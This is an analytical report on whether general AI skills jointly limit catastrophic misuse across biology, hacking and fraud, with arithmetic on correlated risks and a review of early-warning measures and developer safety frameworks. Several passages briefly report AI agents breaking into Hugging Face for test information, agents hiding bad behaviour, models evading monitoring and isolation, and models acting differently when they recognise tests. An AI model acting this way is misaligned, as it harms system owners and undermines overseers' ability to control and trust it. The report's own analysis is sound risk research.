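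How much general AI skills matter to biological risk depends on whether a written test can capture tacit knowledge. *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, an interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange, treats a virology troubleshooting test as a measure of such knowledge. AI models outscored experts on that test. Ouagrham-Gormley considers this definition of tacit knowledge too narrow. She grants that scientists can put some of it into words, but argues that other kinds pass from one person to another only through long work side by side. She adds that a beginner can't tell a correct AI answer from a wrong one. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI gave novices no clear advantage, which fits her view, although the trial used models from mid-2025.

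But AI can do more than provide written instructions. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* says a list of instructions is unlikely to be enough, but that AI-assisted training, standard methods and automation might together erode the barrier.

Ouagrham-Gormley names seven stages of a weapons programme, each with its own skills. Under the product formula, a group with a 50% chance of success at each stage has a 0.8% chance overall. If AI raises one stage to 90%, the overall chance is still only 1.4%, which supports her complaint that many assessments look only at the earliest stage. If better troubleshooting raises all seven stages to 70%, the overall chance becomes 8.2%. A general skill that helps modestly at every stage would matter more than excellent help with one, but nobody has shown that AI provides such a skill. The record of state programmes may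 also make the task look harder than it would be for a small group that wants far less than a Soviet factory produced.

### Turning access into money

Breaking into a computer doesn't by itself earn a criminal any money. In September 2026, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued on their website, AI as Normal Technology, that most cybercriminals are surprisingly low-tech and that "the barrier is monetization, not exploitation". Ransomware fits this view, since it spread widely only after cryptocurrency and prepaid vouchers made remote payment practical.

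The most direct evidence comes from Hughes and colleagues, who drew on more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. Criminals were very interested in generative AI, but it had not greatly lowered the skill that newcomers needed or disrupted established business models. Beginners got little from AI coding tools because they could already copy ready-made scripts. Skilled criminals used AI mainly for ordinary programming help. The clearest effects were in areas that criminals had already automated, such as manipulating search results, running social media bots and some romance scams.

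The earlier cost formula explains why better hacking may not lead to much more crime. If hacking is half the cost of a crime and collecting the money is the other half, free hacking only doubles the number of crimes a budget can pay for. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe discusses whether AI could give criminals a hundredfold return. If that return came only from lower costs, AI would have to take over work that makes up at least 99% of the cost of a crime.

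This argument weakens the idea of a shared bottleneck less than it first appears to. Hughes and colleagues say many criminal businesses stay small because "boring" work is hard to automate: administration, managing customers and cashing out. AI agents that can do long office jobs could take over much of the first two. Cashing out takes more than office skills, because banks, police and payment companies actively work to prevent it.

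Their evidence also covers only the cybercrime underground, leaving out states and serious organised crime. They published it in March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced how many software flaws Claude Mythos Preview had found. And attackers who don't want money, such as a spy copying government records or a saboteur shutting down a hospital, can succeed without being paid. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face for information about a test, so no bank could have stopped them by blocking a payment.

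### Defenders gain the same skills

Software developers have long used tools that find flaws faster than any unaided person could. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that anyone could download these tools, yet the tools strengthened defence because defenders had more funding and better access to the systems they were testing. Saxe says AI has also favoured defenders so far, by helping them fix large numbers of flaws and monitor networks.

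Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, however. If defenders learn of new flaws at a steady rate, the number waiting for a fix is

number found per month × average months to fix.

If people find 100 software flaws a month and each takes two months to fix, 200 are unfixed at any time. If AI finds ten times as many and halves the time to fix each one, 1,000 are unfixed. The backlog matters most if attackers can find the same flaws. It should eventually shrink as developers run out of old flaws to fix, so AI could favour attackers for a few years and defenders afterwards. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, similarly says in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that moving first brings a "significant but perishable" advantage.

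Organisations vary greatly in how fast they can apply a fix. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls that in 2003 his investment bank cut itself off from the internet for a week to patch the flaw that the SQL Slammer worm exploited. A hospital may not be able to do that. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies face real risk. They also acknowledge that earlier automated attacks completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, when fifteen-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites.

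Defenses in biology can't spread as fast as a software update, which can reach millions of machines overnight. AI can speed up vaccine development, but people still have to make the vaccine and give it to patients. Moulange also notes that AI design tools have produced altered toxin sequences that standard screening of DNA orders would miss. Developers can improve the screening, but that helps only at suppliers that use it. So AI skills don't automatically give defenders an advantage in biology, though defenders can still make materials harder to get.

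### What the "normal technology" authors got wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of sudden AI catastrophe. Their original 2025 essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes the invention of new AI methods from their diffusion, the slower process by which society adopts them. It describes diffusion as slow where safety is critical. They don't apply this argument to misuse, because an attacker can skip the slow changes that a company has to make.

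In September 2026 they named three mistakes. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise before release, while companies develop and test models. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed "jaggedness", the tendency of AI to be much better at some things than others, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve at hacking.

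If AI abilities improve unevenly, slow average progress is less reassuring, because abilities in one dangerous field could still improve quickly. But that unevenness also makes a leap in hacking ability weaker evidence that similar leaps in weapons or fraud will follow.

The authors still think events support their expectation of gradual change. AI agents' bad behaviour became widely known while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were poor at hiding what they did. This is encouraging evidence about the past year, but it doesn't guarantee future warnings, because a more capable agent might hide its behaviour better.

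They still prefer defences against specific risks. They reject the assumption that a rogue agent poses an endless number of dangers, and they consider hacking urgent because agents can do it by themselves. For agents run by legitimate companies, they want more investment in control (restrictions and monitoring outside the model), not only in alignment (changes to the model itself). Neither stops a malicious user, so they also recommend protecting hospitals and power grids, screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. They consider limits on access to models fragile, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

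This approach works well if each danger has its own remaining obstacle. If one general skill removed the last obstacle in several fields, governments would have to strengthen many defences at once. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe the US government as bad at that kind of coordination. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects more broadly, disputing that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control is enough without alignment, and that society can give "speculative" risks low priority.

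### Predictions that could test both sides

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper defines a major event as one causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He expects the attacker to use either an open model or a closed one with poor safeguards. Removing an open model's safeguards costs at most a few thousand dollars, and users have already uploaded about 15,000 models without safeguards to Hugging Face.

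Casper's prediction about the type of model mainly tests how well safeguards work, and sceptics could accept it. His expectations about timing are more useful here. He says open models reliably stay about six months behind closed ones, so an open model might match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. The table shows what each side should expect to see, inferred from its arguments.

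| Event | If the sceptics are right | If general skills were the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Open models match Mythos 5 at hacking | Criminal losses grow slowly, because cashing out is still hard | Losses rise sharply within months, with many unskilled attackers |
| First major biological or chemical attack | A trained, well-equipped team carries it out | People with little training carry it out with AI help throughout |
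| Harm in several fields | Serious cyberattacks come years before AI-assisted biological ones | Both become more common at nearly the same time |

The hacking test should produce results first, because criminals attempt many attacks and researchers can compare losses before and after an open model's release. A single biological attack would be weaker evidence, since investigators might not be able to tell how much the AI contributed.

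We would also learn little from a year or two without a catastrophe. In a 2026 survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If that risk is spread evenly, it is about 4% to 5% a year. Even if the forecasters are right, two years without such an event would be about 90% likely. Casper thinks the risk will be credible within months or a year or two, if it isn't already, but he doesn't say an attack is likely that soon.

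### Where scepticism is strongest

Sceptics argue that a different obstacle limits each kind of misuse: lack of practical knowledge for biological weapons, the difficulty of cashing out for cybercrime, and, for terrorism, lack of motive or a preference for simple methods. If they are right, no single AI skill would remove all of these obstacles, so even rapid progress in one skill wouldn't make misuse jump across domains at once.

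The case that general AI skills are not what holds catastrophe back is strongest for states, which already employ skilled people, and for novices who want to make biological weapons, who lack much besides planning and computer skills. It is also strong for criminals who need to get paid, though cheap office work by AI could let them expand their operations. It is weaker for a small, trained team that has materials but lacks time or help with troubleshooting.

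The argument that general skills aren't what holds catastrophe back is weakest for destructive hacking, where an attacker needs neither rare materials nor payment and many targets are slow to patch. It also applies less to AI systems acting alone, which don't need a person with a motive. They also don't need to turn stolen data into cash, unless they have to pay for their own computers. Materials and defenders would still limit them, but so would their own weakness at long tasks, error recovery and physical work.

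## How should total risk be estimated when dangers share a cause?

If each harm's chance stays the same, a shared cause makes it less likely that at least one harm happens but more likely that several happen together. Which effect matters more depends on whether people could recover from one harm but not from three. The AI risk reports and models described below mostly assess each kind of danger alone, so they don't answer this question.

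### Three harms and one missing skill

Suppose that three harms, such as a major cyberattack, a biological attack and a wave of fraud, each have a 10% chance (an invented figure) of happening in a given period. If they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.9³, or 72.9%, so the chance of at least one is 27.1%.

Now suppose that all three depend on a general skill that AI systems lack, and that the skill has a 20% chance of arriving during the period. Each harm has a 45% chance if it arrives and a 1.25% chance if it doesn't. Overall, each harm still has a chance of

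0.2 · 45% + 0.8 · 1.25% = 10%.

The chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.55³, or 83.4%, if the skill arrives, and 1 − 0.9875³, or 3.7%, if it doesn't. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives 19.6%. The table shows the other results and the lowest and highest values possible when each harm has a 10% chance.

| Outcome | Independent harms | Shared skill | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one harm | 27.1% | 19.6% | 10% to 30% |
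| At least two harms | 2.8% | 8.5% | 0% to 15% |
| All three harms | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0% to 10% |

A shared cause lowers the chance of at least one harm but raises the chance of several at once. In 1,000 such periods, about 300 harms happen in both cases, because each of the three happens in a tenth of the periods. Independent harms are spread over about 271 periods, while those with a shared cause fall in about 196. A shared cause therefore leaves more periods free of harm, but the periods with harm have more harms on average.

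The range for at least one harm follows from a general rule. If the separate chances are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

largest *p* ≤ chance of at least one ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ,

and the upper limit can't exceed 100%. The chance is 10% if the three harms always happen together and 30% if they never do. This rule requires no knowledge of what causes the harms.

Assuming that rare harms are independent makes little difference to the estimated chance that at least one occurs. If three harms each have a one in a thousand chance, independence gives almost exactly three in a thousand, which is also the upper limit. The assumption matters far more for the chance that all three occur, which is one in a billion if they are independent and could be as high as one in a thousand if they aren't.

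AI agents built on the same model can fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. In one set of tests in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), one of two such agents failed 39.4% of its missions and the other failed 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions. Both actually failed on 36.3%, close to the highest possible figure of 37.2%. At least one failed on about 40% of missions, compared with the 62% expected from independent failures. Agents built on different companies' models also tended to fail together, though less strongly. In some of the tests, one agent passed its work to the other, so the first agent's failure may have caused the second's.

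### Shared causes and shared errors

An error shared by several risk estimates differs from a shared cause because it affects only the estimates, not what happens in the world. For example, an assessor might use the same flawed method to test a model's skills in hacking, biology and fraud. If the method underestimates those skills, all three risk estimates will be too low, even if the harms are unrelated.

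Both kinds of dependence affect the arithmetic similarly. Suppose an assessor thinks the three harms are independent but can't tell whether each has a 2% chance or an 18% chance. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the average is 10%, as before. The chance of at least one harm is then 25.4%, and the chance of at least two is 4.3%. These figures lie between the independent and shared-skill results in the table.

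A shared error and a shared cause need different remedies. Better tests can correct a shared error, but they don't make anyone safer unless people act on the results. A shared cause lets defenders reduce several dangers at once. In the shared-skill example, eliminating one of the three harms reduces the chance that at least one occurs from 19.6% to 15.9%, while preventing AI from gaining the skill reduces it to 3.7%. Preventing that may be unrealistic for a skill with many legitimate uses, but a safeguard that stops people from misusing the skill in all three domains would have a similar effect.

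### When harms compete for the same help

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that expected losses can be added even when harms aren't independent. But this works only if the estimate of each loss accounts for the other harms. A disaster that a country could otherwise handle may do much more damage if it happens while emergency services are busy with another.

Suppose each of the three harms injures 1,000 people and hospitals can treat 1,200 at once. The expected number of injured people is 300 whether the harms are independent or share a cause. If the harms in a period happen close together, two of them leave 800 people without treatment and three leave 1,800. The expected number without treatment is about 23 if the harms are independent and 87 if they share a cause. Assessing each harm separately would miss this shortfall, because one harm alone leaves nobody untreated.

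A cyberattack that shuts down hospital computers during an outbreak would do more harm than the two events would separately, because hospitals could treat fewer people. Losses can also overlap. If one attack has already shut down a company's network, a second attack on it may do little further damage. An assessor therefore has to work out how particular harms would interact instead of assuming that their combined effect is always worse than their sum.

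### Common-cause failure in reactors

Nuclear engineers have dealt with shared causes of failure for decades because reactors rely on backup equipment. Two pumps are little safer than one if the same flood or maintenance error disables both. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guidance on modelling such failures to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

The simplest method is the beta factor model, in which β is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If each of two pumps has a chance *q* of failing when needed, the chance that both fail is approximately

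β · *q* + ((1 − β) · *q*)².

Suppose *q* is 1% and β is 10%. The common cause contributes 0.1% and separate failures contribute about 0.008%, for a total of 0.108%. If the pumps were independent, the chance would be only 0.01%. Adding a third pump reduces the total only to about 0.100%, because it doesn't protect against the common cause. With independent pumps, a third would reduce the chance to 0.0001%.

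Safeguards on AI systems could fail for the same reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated. A new technique is therefore worth more if it fails for different reasons from the existing ones.

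The beta factor model is too crude for harms that share an AI skill. It assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs, as the software company PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, but in the three-harm example the skill's arrival raises each harm's chance only to 45%. If an assessor chose β to match the correct 1.8% chance of all three harms, the model would put the chance of at least two at 3.7% instead of 8.5%. Nuclear analysts often use more detailed models that allow some components to fail together while others keep working.

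These estimates are difficult even with operating records. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has found that an increased potential for common-cause failure often contributes substantially to the risk from a safety lapse. But the NRC warns that uncertainty in the models can lead analysts to overestimate it. No comparable record exists for AI-enabled catastrophes, so any value of β for them would be a judgement.

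### Mortgage defaults in 2008

The 2008 financial crisis shows what can happen when analysts underestimate a shared cause. Banks had pooled mortgage bonds and sold the pools in slices. The riskiest slices took the first losses, so the safest ones would lose money only if many bonds defaulted.

The three-harm example also applies to a small pool of this kind, with three bonds that each have a 10% chance of default and a safest slice that loses money only if all three default. An analyst who assumes the defaults are independent would estimate a 0.1% chance of that loss. If the bonds share a cause as the three harms do, the chance is 1.8%, about eighteen times as high, even though the analyst was right about each bond's chance of default.

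Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts allowed for some correlation between mortgage defaults, but too little. Falling house prices across the United States then led borrowers in many places to default at around the same time. Analysts had also underestimated the chance that individual borrowers would default, an error shared across many of their estimates, partly because they relied on data from years of rising prices.

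The comparison with mortgages suggests caution about using data from a calm period to estimate how dangers from AI are connected. If AI doesn't yet have the skill those dangers depend on, past incidents in different domains may look unrelated. AI risk assessors also have almost no catastrophes to learn from, whereas mortgage analysts had many defaults to study.

### How Toby Ord combines risks

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. His largest estimates for individual risks are one in ten for AI that doesn't share human values, one in thirty for engineered pandemics, one in thirty for unforeseen risks from human activity, and one in fifty for other known risks from human activity.

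Adding Ord's smaller estimates for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage brings the sum to about 19%. If the risks were independent, the total would be about 18%, slightly above Ord's 17%. This difference means little because Ord intends his figures only as rough orders of magnitude. But he expects the risks to be positively correlated, since they have common causes, such as war between great powers, and common solutions, such as better international institutions. He treats this correlation as good news because it lowers the total.

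This conclusion depends on how bad each outcome is. *Total existential risk*, an online encyclopedia entry based on Ord's book, explains that risks can be compared by how much each contributes to the total. The comparison assumes that the catastrophes are equally severe and differ only in probability. If one catastrophe destroys humanity's future, a second adds no further loss, so the right measure is the chance of at least one.

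For harms that people can recover from, the chance of several at once matters too. A country might recover from a cyberattack or an outbreak but not from both together. Correlation between the two would then raise the chance of a permanent loss, which would be bad even on Ord's measure. Ord's idea of a risk factor covers part of this problem. A risk factor raises the chance of existential catastrophe without being one itself, as a great-power war might. A new general AI skill could also be a risk factor.

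### Developers rate each danger separately

The risk reports that Anthropic publishes under its current safety policy don't give a single figure for total risk. The first evaluates catastrophic risk "in several categories". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 report is also divided by type of risk. It gives separate ratings for the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings and the risk from new chemical or biological weapons, and both ratings are low.

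GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that these reports go further than the documents Anthropic publishes with each model, partly because they assess overall risk. But an overall rating for one category is not a total across categories, and ratings in words can't be added. If "low" meant a 2% chance of catastrophe in each of three categories, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be from 2% to 6%, depending on how much the risks overlapped. OpenAI also sets separate capability thresholds for each domain.

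Separate ratings are useful because biology and hacking require different experts, tests and safeguards, and a single total could hide a serious problem in one of them. Developers could keep the separate ratings and also report how a new general skill would affect them all.

### What the quantitative models leave out

Researchers have begun to estimate AI risks in numbers, but mostly one domain at a time. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use the earlier formula for expected harm, multiplying attempts, chance of success and severity, but they split attempts into the number of attackers and how often each one tries. They estimate each quantity without AI and then with it, using test scores and expert judgement. They intend the method for cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but build a separate model for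 each scenario. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to hacking, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the same six steps for biological risk. Neither paper combines the two domains into one estimate.

Murray and colleagues do allow for some shared causes within a scenario, such as an attacker's skill, a single variable that can affect several steps of an attack. They also address one kind of shared error, in which an expert who is pessimistic about one step can also be pessimistic about the next. In each run of their simulation, they take all the estimates from the same expert, because mixing experts would let their errors partly cancel out.

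However, their method doesn't measure how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success, although they acknowledge that better odds could attract more attackers. Omitting this relationship can distort even the expected harm. Suppose it is equally likely that 5 people attack with a 2% chance of success each or that 15 people attack with an 8% chance each. Multiplying the averages, 10 people and 5%, gives 0.5 expected successes. The correct figure is 0.65, because more people attack when the odds are better.

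Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current risk models assume their quantities are independent. They say this assumption is "rarely justified" because AI abilities tend to improve together. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

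Assuming that the steps of an attack are independent makes the risk look too low when every step must succeed. If ten steps each have an 80% chance, the attack has an 11% chance of succeeding if they are independent, but the chance could be as high as 80% if one underlying ability decides all ten. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves a related result that for AI systems that defend networks, positive correlation between failures lowers the risk when a single failure is enough to ruin the outcome, but raises it when the system has backups and fails only if all of them do. Murray and colleagues avoid some of the error from assuming independence by asking experts for each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps have succeeded.

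The models also leave out many scenarios. Murray and colleagues' example categories for hacking alone give 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, but they model only a few. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that many current estimates are effectively lower bounds. This makes the estimates more useful for comparing defences than for showing that a system is safe.

### Building a combined estimate

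Total risk is hard to estimate partly because the number of possible correlations grows faster than the number of quantities in a model. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, while one with ten quantities has 45. Combining three domains with ten quantities each would give 435 pairs. Experts could not estimate so many correlations reliably, and uncertainty about them might outweigh the benefit of including them.

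A shared skill would make this simpler, because experts could estimate the chance that the skill arrives and then judge each of the 30 quantities with and without it, instead of estimating 435 correlations. Jackson and colleagues propose that researchers standardise parts that several risk models can reuse, and a general skill such as error recovery could be one of these parts. Assessors could then report the chance of at least one harm, at least two, and all three, along with the limits that apply if they have misjudged the connections.

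The estimate would still depend heavily on how much the skill changes each danger. Suppose its arrival raised each harm's chance only from 8.75% to 15%. Each harm would again have a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one would be 26.9% and the chance of at least two would be 2.9%, almost the same as if the harms were independent. Experts would therefore need to judge whether the skill is the main thing missing in each domain.

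## Can general skills give early warning of several dangers?

Measures of general skills can give some early warning, but they can't show which danger will come first. On past data, an alarm based on METR's time horizons would have sounded 2 to 14 months, depending on the threshold chosen, before an AI system first completed a simulated attack on a company network. A single case can't show how often such an alarm would be wrong. General measures are therefore more useful for deciding when to test models more closely than for deciding when to stop developing them.

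### Four demands on a warning measure

A useful warning measure has to change far enough ahead of the danger for people to act, seldom give false alarms, and keep working at the levels of ability that matter. These requirements can conflict. A warning triggered at a low level of ability leaves more time to act but is also more likely to be false.

For time horizons, the amount of notice is easy to calculate. Suppose a danger becomes practical when the horizon reaches *H*, the alarm sounds at a shorter horizon *a*, and the horizon doubles every *d* months. Then

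notice in months = *d* · log₂(*H*/*a*).

An alarm set at one eighth of the dangerous horizon gives three doublings of notice, which is less time when progress is faster. It gives 21 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, but only about 11 months if it doubles every 3.6 months.

Nobody knows *H* for most dangers, and measurements of the horizon are also uncertain. METR says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. A factor-of-two error would make the warning come one doubling of the horizon too early or too late.

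### UK AISI's precursor tasks

Precursor evaluations test what UK AISI calls "skills upstream of hazardous capabilities", which are skills an AI system would need before it could do something hazardous. In its 2025 trends report, AISI plots success on basic precursor tasks beside success on simplified versions of self-replication and AI research. It says that performance on its autonomy tasks is rising rapidly, but gives no numbers for the precursor tasks. High precursor scores would give early warning only if they came before high scores on the hazardous tasks, and AISI doesn't say whether they did.

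The closest figures come from software tasks in UK AISI's autonomy tests. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of the tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. The length of cyber task that models could complete half the time also rose, from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The two abilities rose together, so neither clearly gave early warning of the other.

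Like RepliBench, precursor tests are better at ruling out a danger than at showing that it exists. They can rule it out only if nobody else supplies the skill the model lacks, so they work better for loss of control than for misuse, where a human user might supply it.

### Does a general index move first?

Ho and colleagues checked how well their general capability index predicts time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that METR had measured, then tested it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Single benchmarks usually did worse, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. With time in minutes, the fitted formula is

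time horizon = exp(3.69 · *C* − 4.58),

where *C* is the model's capability on the original scale of the index.

| Model | *C* | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 1.60 | 4 min | 3.5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 1 h |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 h | 2 h 17 min, later revised to 3 h 34 min |

These are good predictions for such a simple formula, and they can save METR the expense of timing long tasks. But they compare two measurements of the same model, so they don't show what the next model will do.

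The index also gave limited warning about hacking. Ho and colleagues published scores only up to GPT-5, which is too early to compare with the cyber results of 2026. But Epoch AI's index stayed close to its trend that year while hacking ability grew unusually fast, so someone watching only the index would have expected hacking to improve less than it did.

A general index could also give early warning that overall progress is speeding up, which would bring many thresholds closer. Ho and colleagues tested this with simulated data. When progress suddenly became twice as fast, their method usually detected the change within two to three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed, and in up to 54% under some conditions.

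This false-alarm rate matters most when real accelerations are rare. If one period in ten contains an acceleration and the method detects every one, only about 23% of its alarms will be real. The method can also miss real changes. When Ho and colleagues applied it to the historical data, they found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast in 2024, just below the twofold change they required for an alarm. They recommend using the method together with other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

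### How much notice would time horizons have given?

A test on past data needs a measure of general skill and the first occurrence of a dangerous event to compare it with. METR's revised 50% time horizons can serve as the measure. One such event is a model completing a simulated network attack from start to finish. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to do this, and AISI described GPT-5.5 as the second. Another such event is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The table counts calendar months from the release of the first model to reach each alarm level.

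| Alarm level | First model to reach it | Notice before the simulated attack | Notice before the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 14 months | 17 months |
| 3 hours | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months | 11 months |
| 5 hours | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months | 8 months |
| 8 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2 months | 5 months |

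The lower alarm levels seem to give useful notice, but people at the time would have had less. METR originally estimated GPT-5 at under three hours, so a three-hour alarm would not have gone off until Claude Opus 4.5 came out. That cuts the notice before the simulated attack from eight months to five, and the time METR needs to test a model after its release would cut it further.

Two events are too few to show that the alarm works. Both involve hacking, and it is easy to choose a good alarm level after learning what happened. The one-hour alarm would also have sounded for biological weapons and fraud. No comparable first event is known in either field, so the alarm could have been either false or early. Estimating a false-alarm rate would require many more cases, with alarm levels chosen in advance.

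Domain tests also gave early warning. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level cyber task, months before a model completed a simulated attack. That result was also specific to hacking, whereas a time horizon of a few hours could have been a sign of almost any danger.

### General autonomy in OpenAI's safety rules

OpenAI's safety rules once treated general autonomy as a single category, called Model Autonomy. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split it into three. AI self-improvement became a "tracked" category, for which OpenAI sets capability thresholds and requires safeguards when a model reaches them. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became "research" categories, for which OpenAI develops tests but has no such thresholds.

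OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient to cause a serious harm such as a cyberattack. To become a tracked category, an ability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the ability.
3. The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
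4. The harm was not achievable in the same way with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

General skills don't fit these criteria well because they contribute to harm in many ways and are hard to measure rigorously. OpenAI says a research category may lack good enough tests, or it may cause no direct harm but weaken the safeguards against other risks.

Long-range autonomy doesn't trigger safeguards by itself, but OpenAI still plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model has it and also reaches the High or Critical level in a tracked category. The framework's entry on cybersecurity comes closest to the idea of a shared bottleneck. It warns that a model with both hacking skill and long-range autonomy might get around OpenAI's monitoring and isolation, which would compromise the company's ability to manage "all other risks".

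Events in 2026 challenged these rules. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a long-running model had shown new kinds of failure during limited internal use. The company's existing tests had missed these failures, so it paused access and built new tests. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, before deciding whether the model reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI had taken the same precautionary approach to biology in 2025.

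OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* says that much of the document dates from 2023 and that models are approaching or crossing its thresholds. OpenAI had apparently not published the new version by 18 November 2026, when it described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them. Isolation and monitoring can help even when no test has predicted a particular danger.

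Anthropic's current thresholds, like OpenAI's tracked categories, concern particular dangers. Even Anthropic's threshold for AI research measures an effect in one domain rather than a general skill.

### One general trigger or one for each domain?

A developer could apply safeguards in every domain once a model reaches a certain level of general skill, or wait for a separate warning in each domain, and the two approaches fail in different ways.

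| | One general trigger | One trigger per domain |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | Safeguards in every domain, including those with no new danger | Safeguards in one domain |
| Danger most likely to be missed | One that grows through specialised training or tools | One that has no trigger, or whose tests underestimate the model |

A company's safety framework may have no trigger for some dangers. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, for example, says the company handles persuasion outside the framework, through rules on how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

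False alarms are a problem too. In August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. A general trigger could impose similar delays and overhead on a lot of harmless work.

An example with invented numbers shows when a general trigger is better than separate triggers for each domain. Suppose a new model is dangerous in one of three domains. Each domain with unnecessary safeguards adds a loss of one unit, and missing the danger adds a loss of *M* units. Domain triggers detect the danger 80% of the time and never give false alarms, so their expected loss is 0.2*M*. A general trigger that always detects the danger has a loss of two units, because it also adds safeguards in the two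 harmless domains. The general trigger is better if *M* is more than 10.

The general trigger does worse if some dangers don't depend on general skill. If it misses 10% of dangers for this reason, it beats domain triggers only when *M* is more than 18. If it misses 20% or more, it is never much better than domain triggers, however harmful a missed danger is. At exactly 20%, it misses as many dangers as domain triggers do and still adds unnecessary safeguards.

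Developers can also combine the two approaches. When general skill rises, they could run new tests in every domain and use the results to decide where to add safeguards. A false alarm would then take up some testing time instead of halting training. This works only if developers can run the tests quickly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, then by the end of a three-month round of testing, models can do tasks almost 1.8 times as long as when it began.

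### Why warnings can fail

The last demand may be the hardest to meet, because tests tend to stop working just when models become more dangerous. For example, METR's January 2026 suite couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. If a danger requires a week of unaided work, a suite with that limit can't show whether a model is close to that level or far beyond it.

Performance can also rise without a new model. An AI agent depends on a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and helps it divide up tasks. UK AISI found that in late 2024, the best scaffolds raised average success on a software engineering test by almost 40% over a basic scaffold. Historically, the strongest new models with a basic scaffold did not match the best agents built on the previous generation of models. A developer that tests only with a basic scaffold could therefore underestimate what its users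 will soon be able to do, although AISI's latest results suggest that the gap between basic and better scaffolds may be closing.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. AISI observed this in a few of the more than 2,700 records it examined, but found no sign that the models deliberately underperformed.
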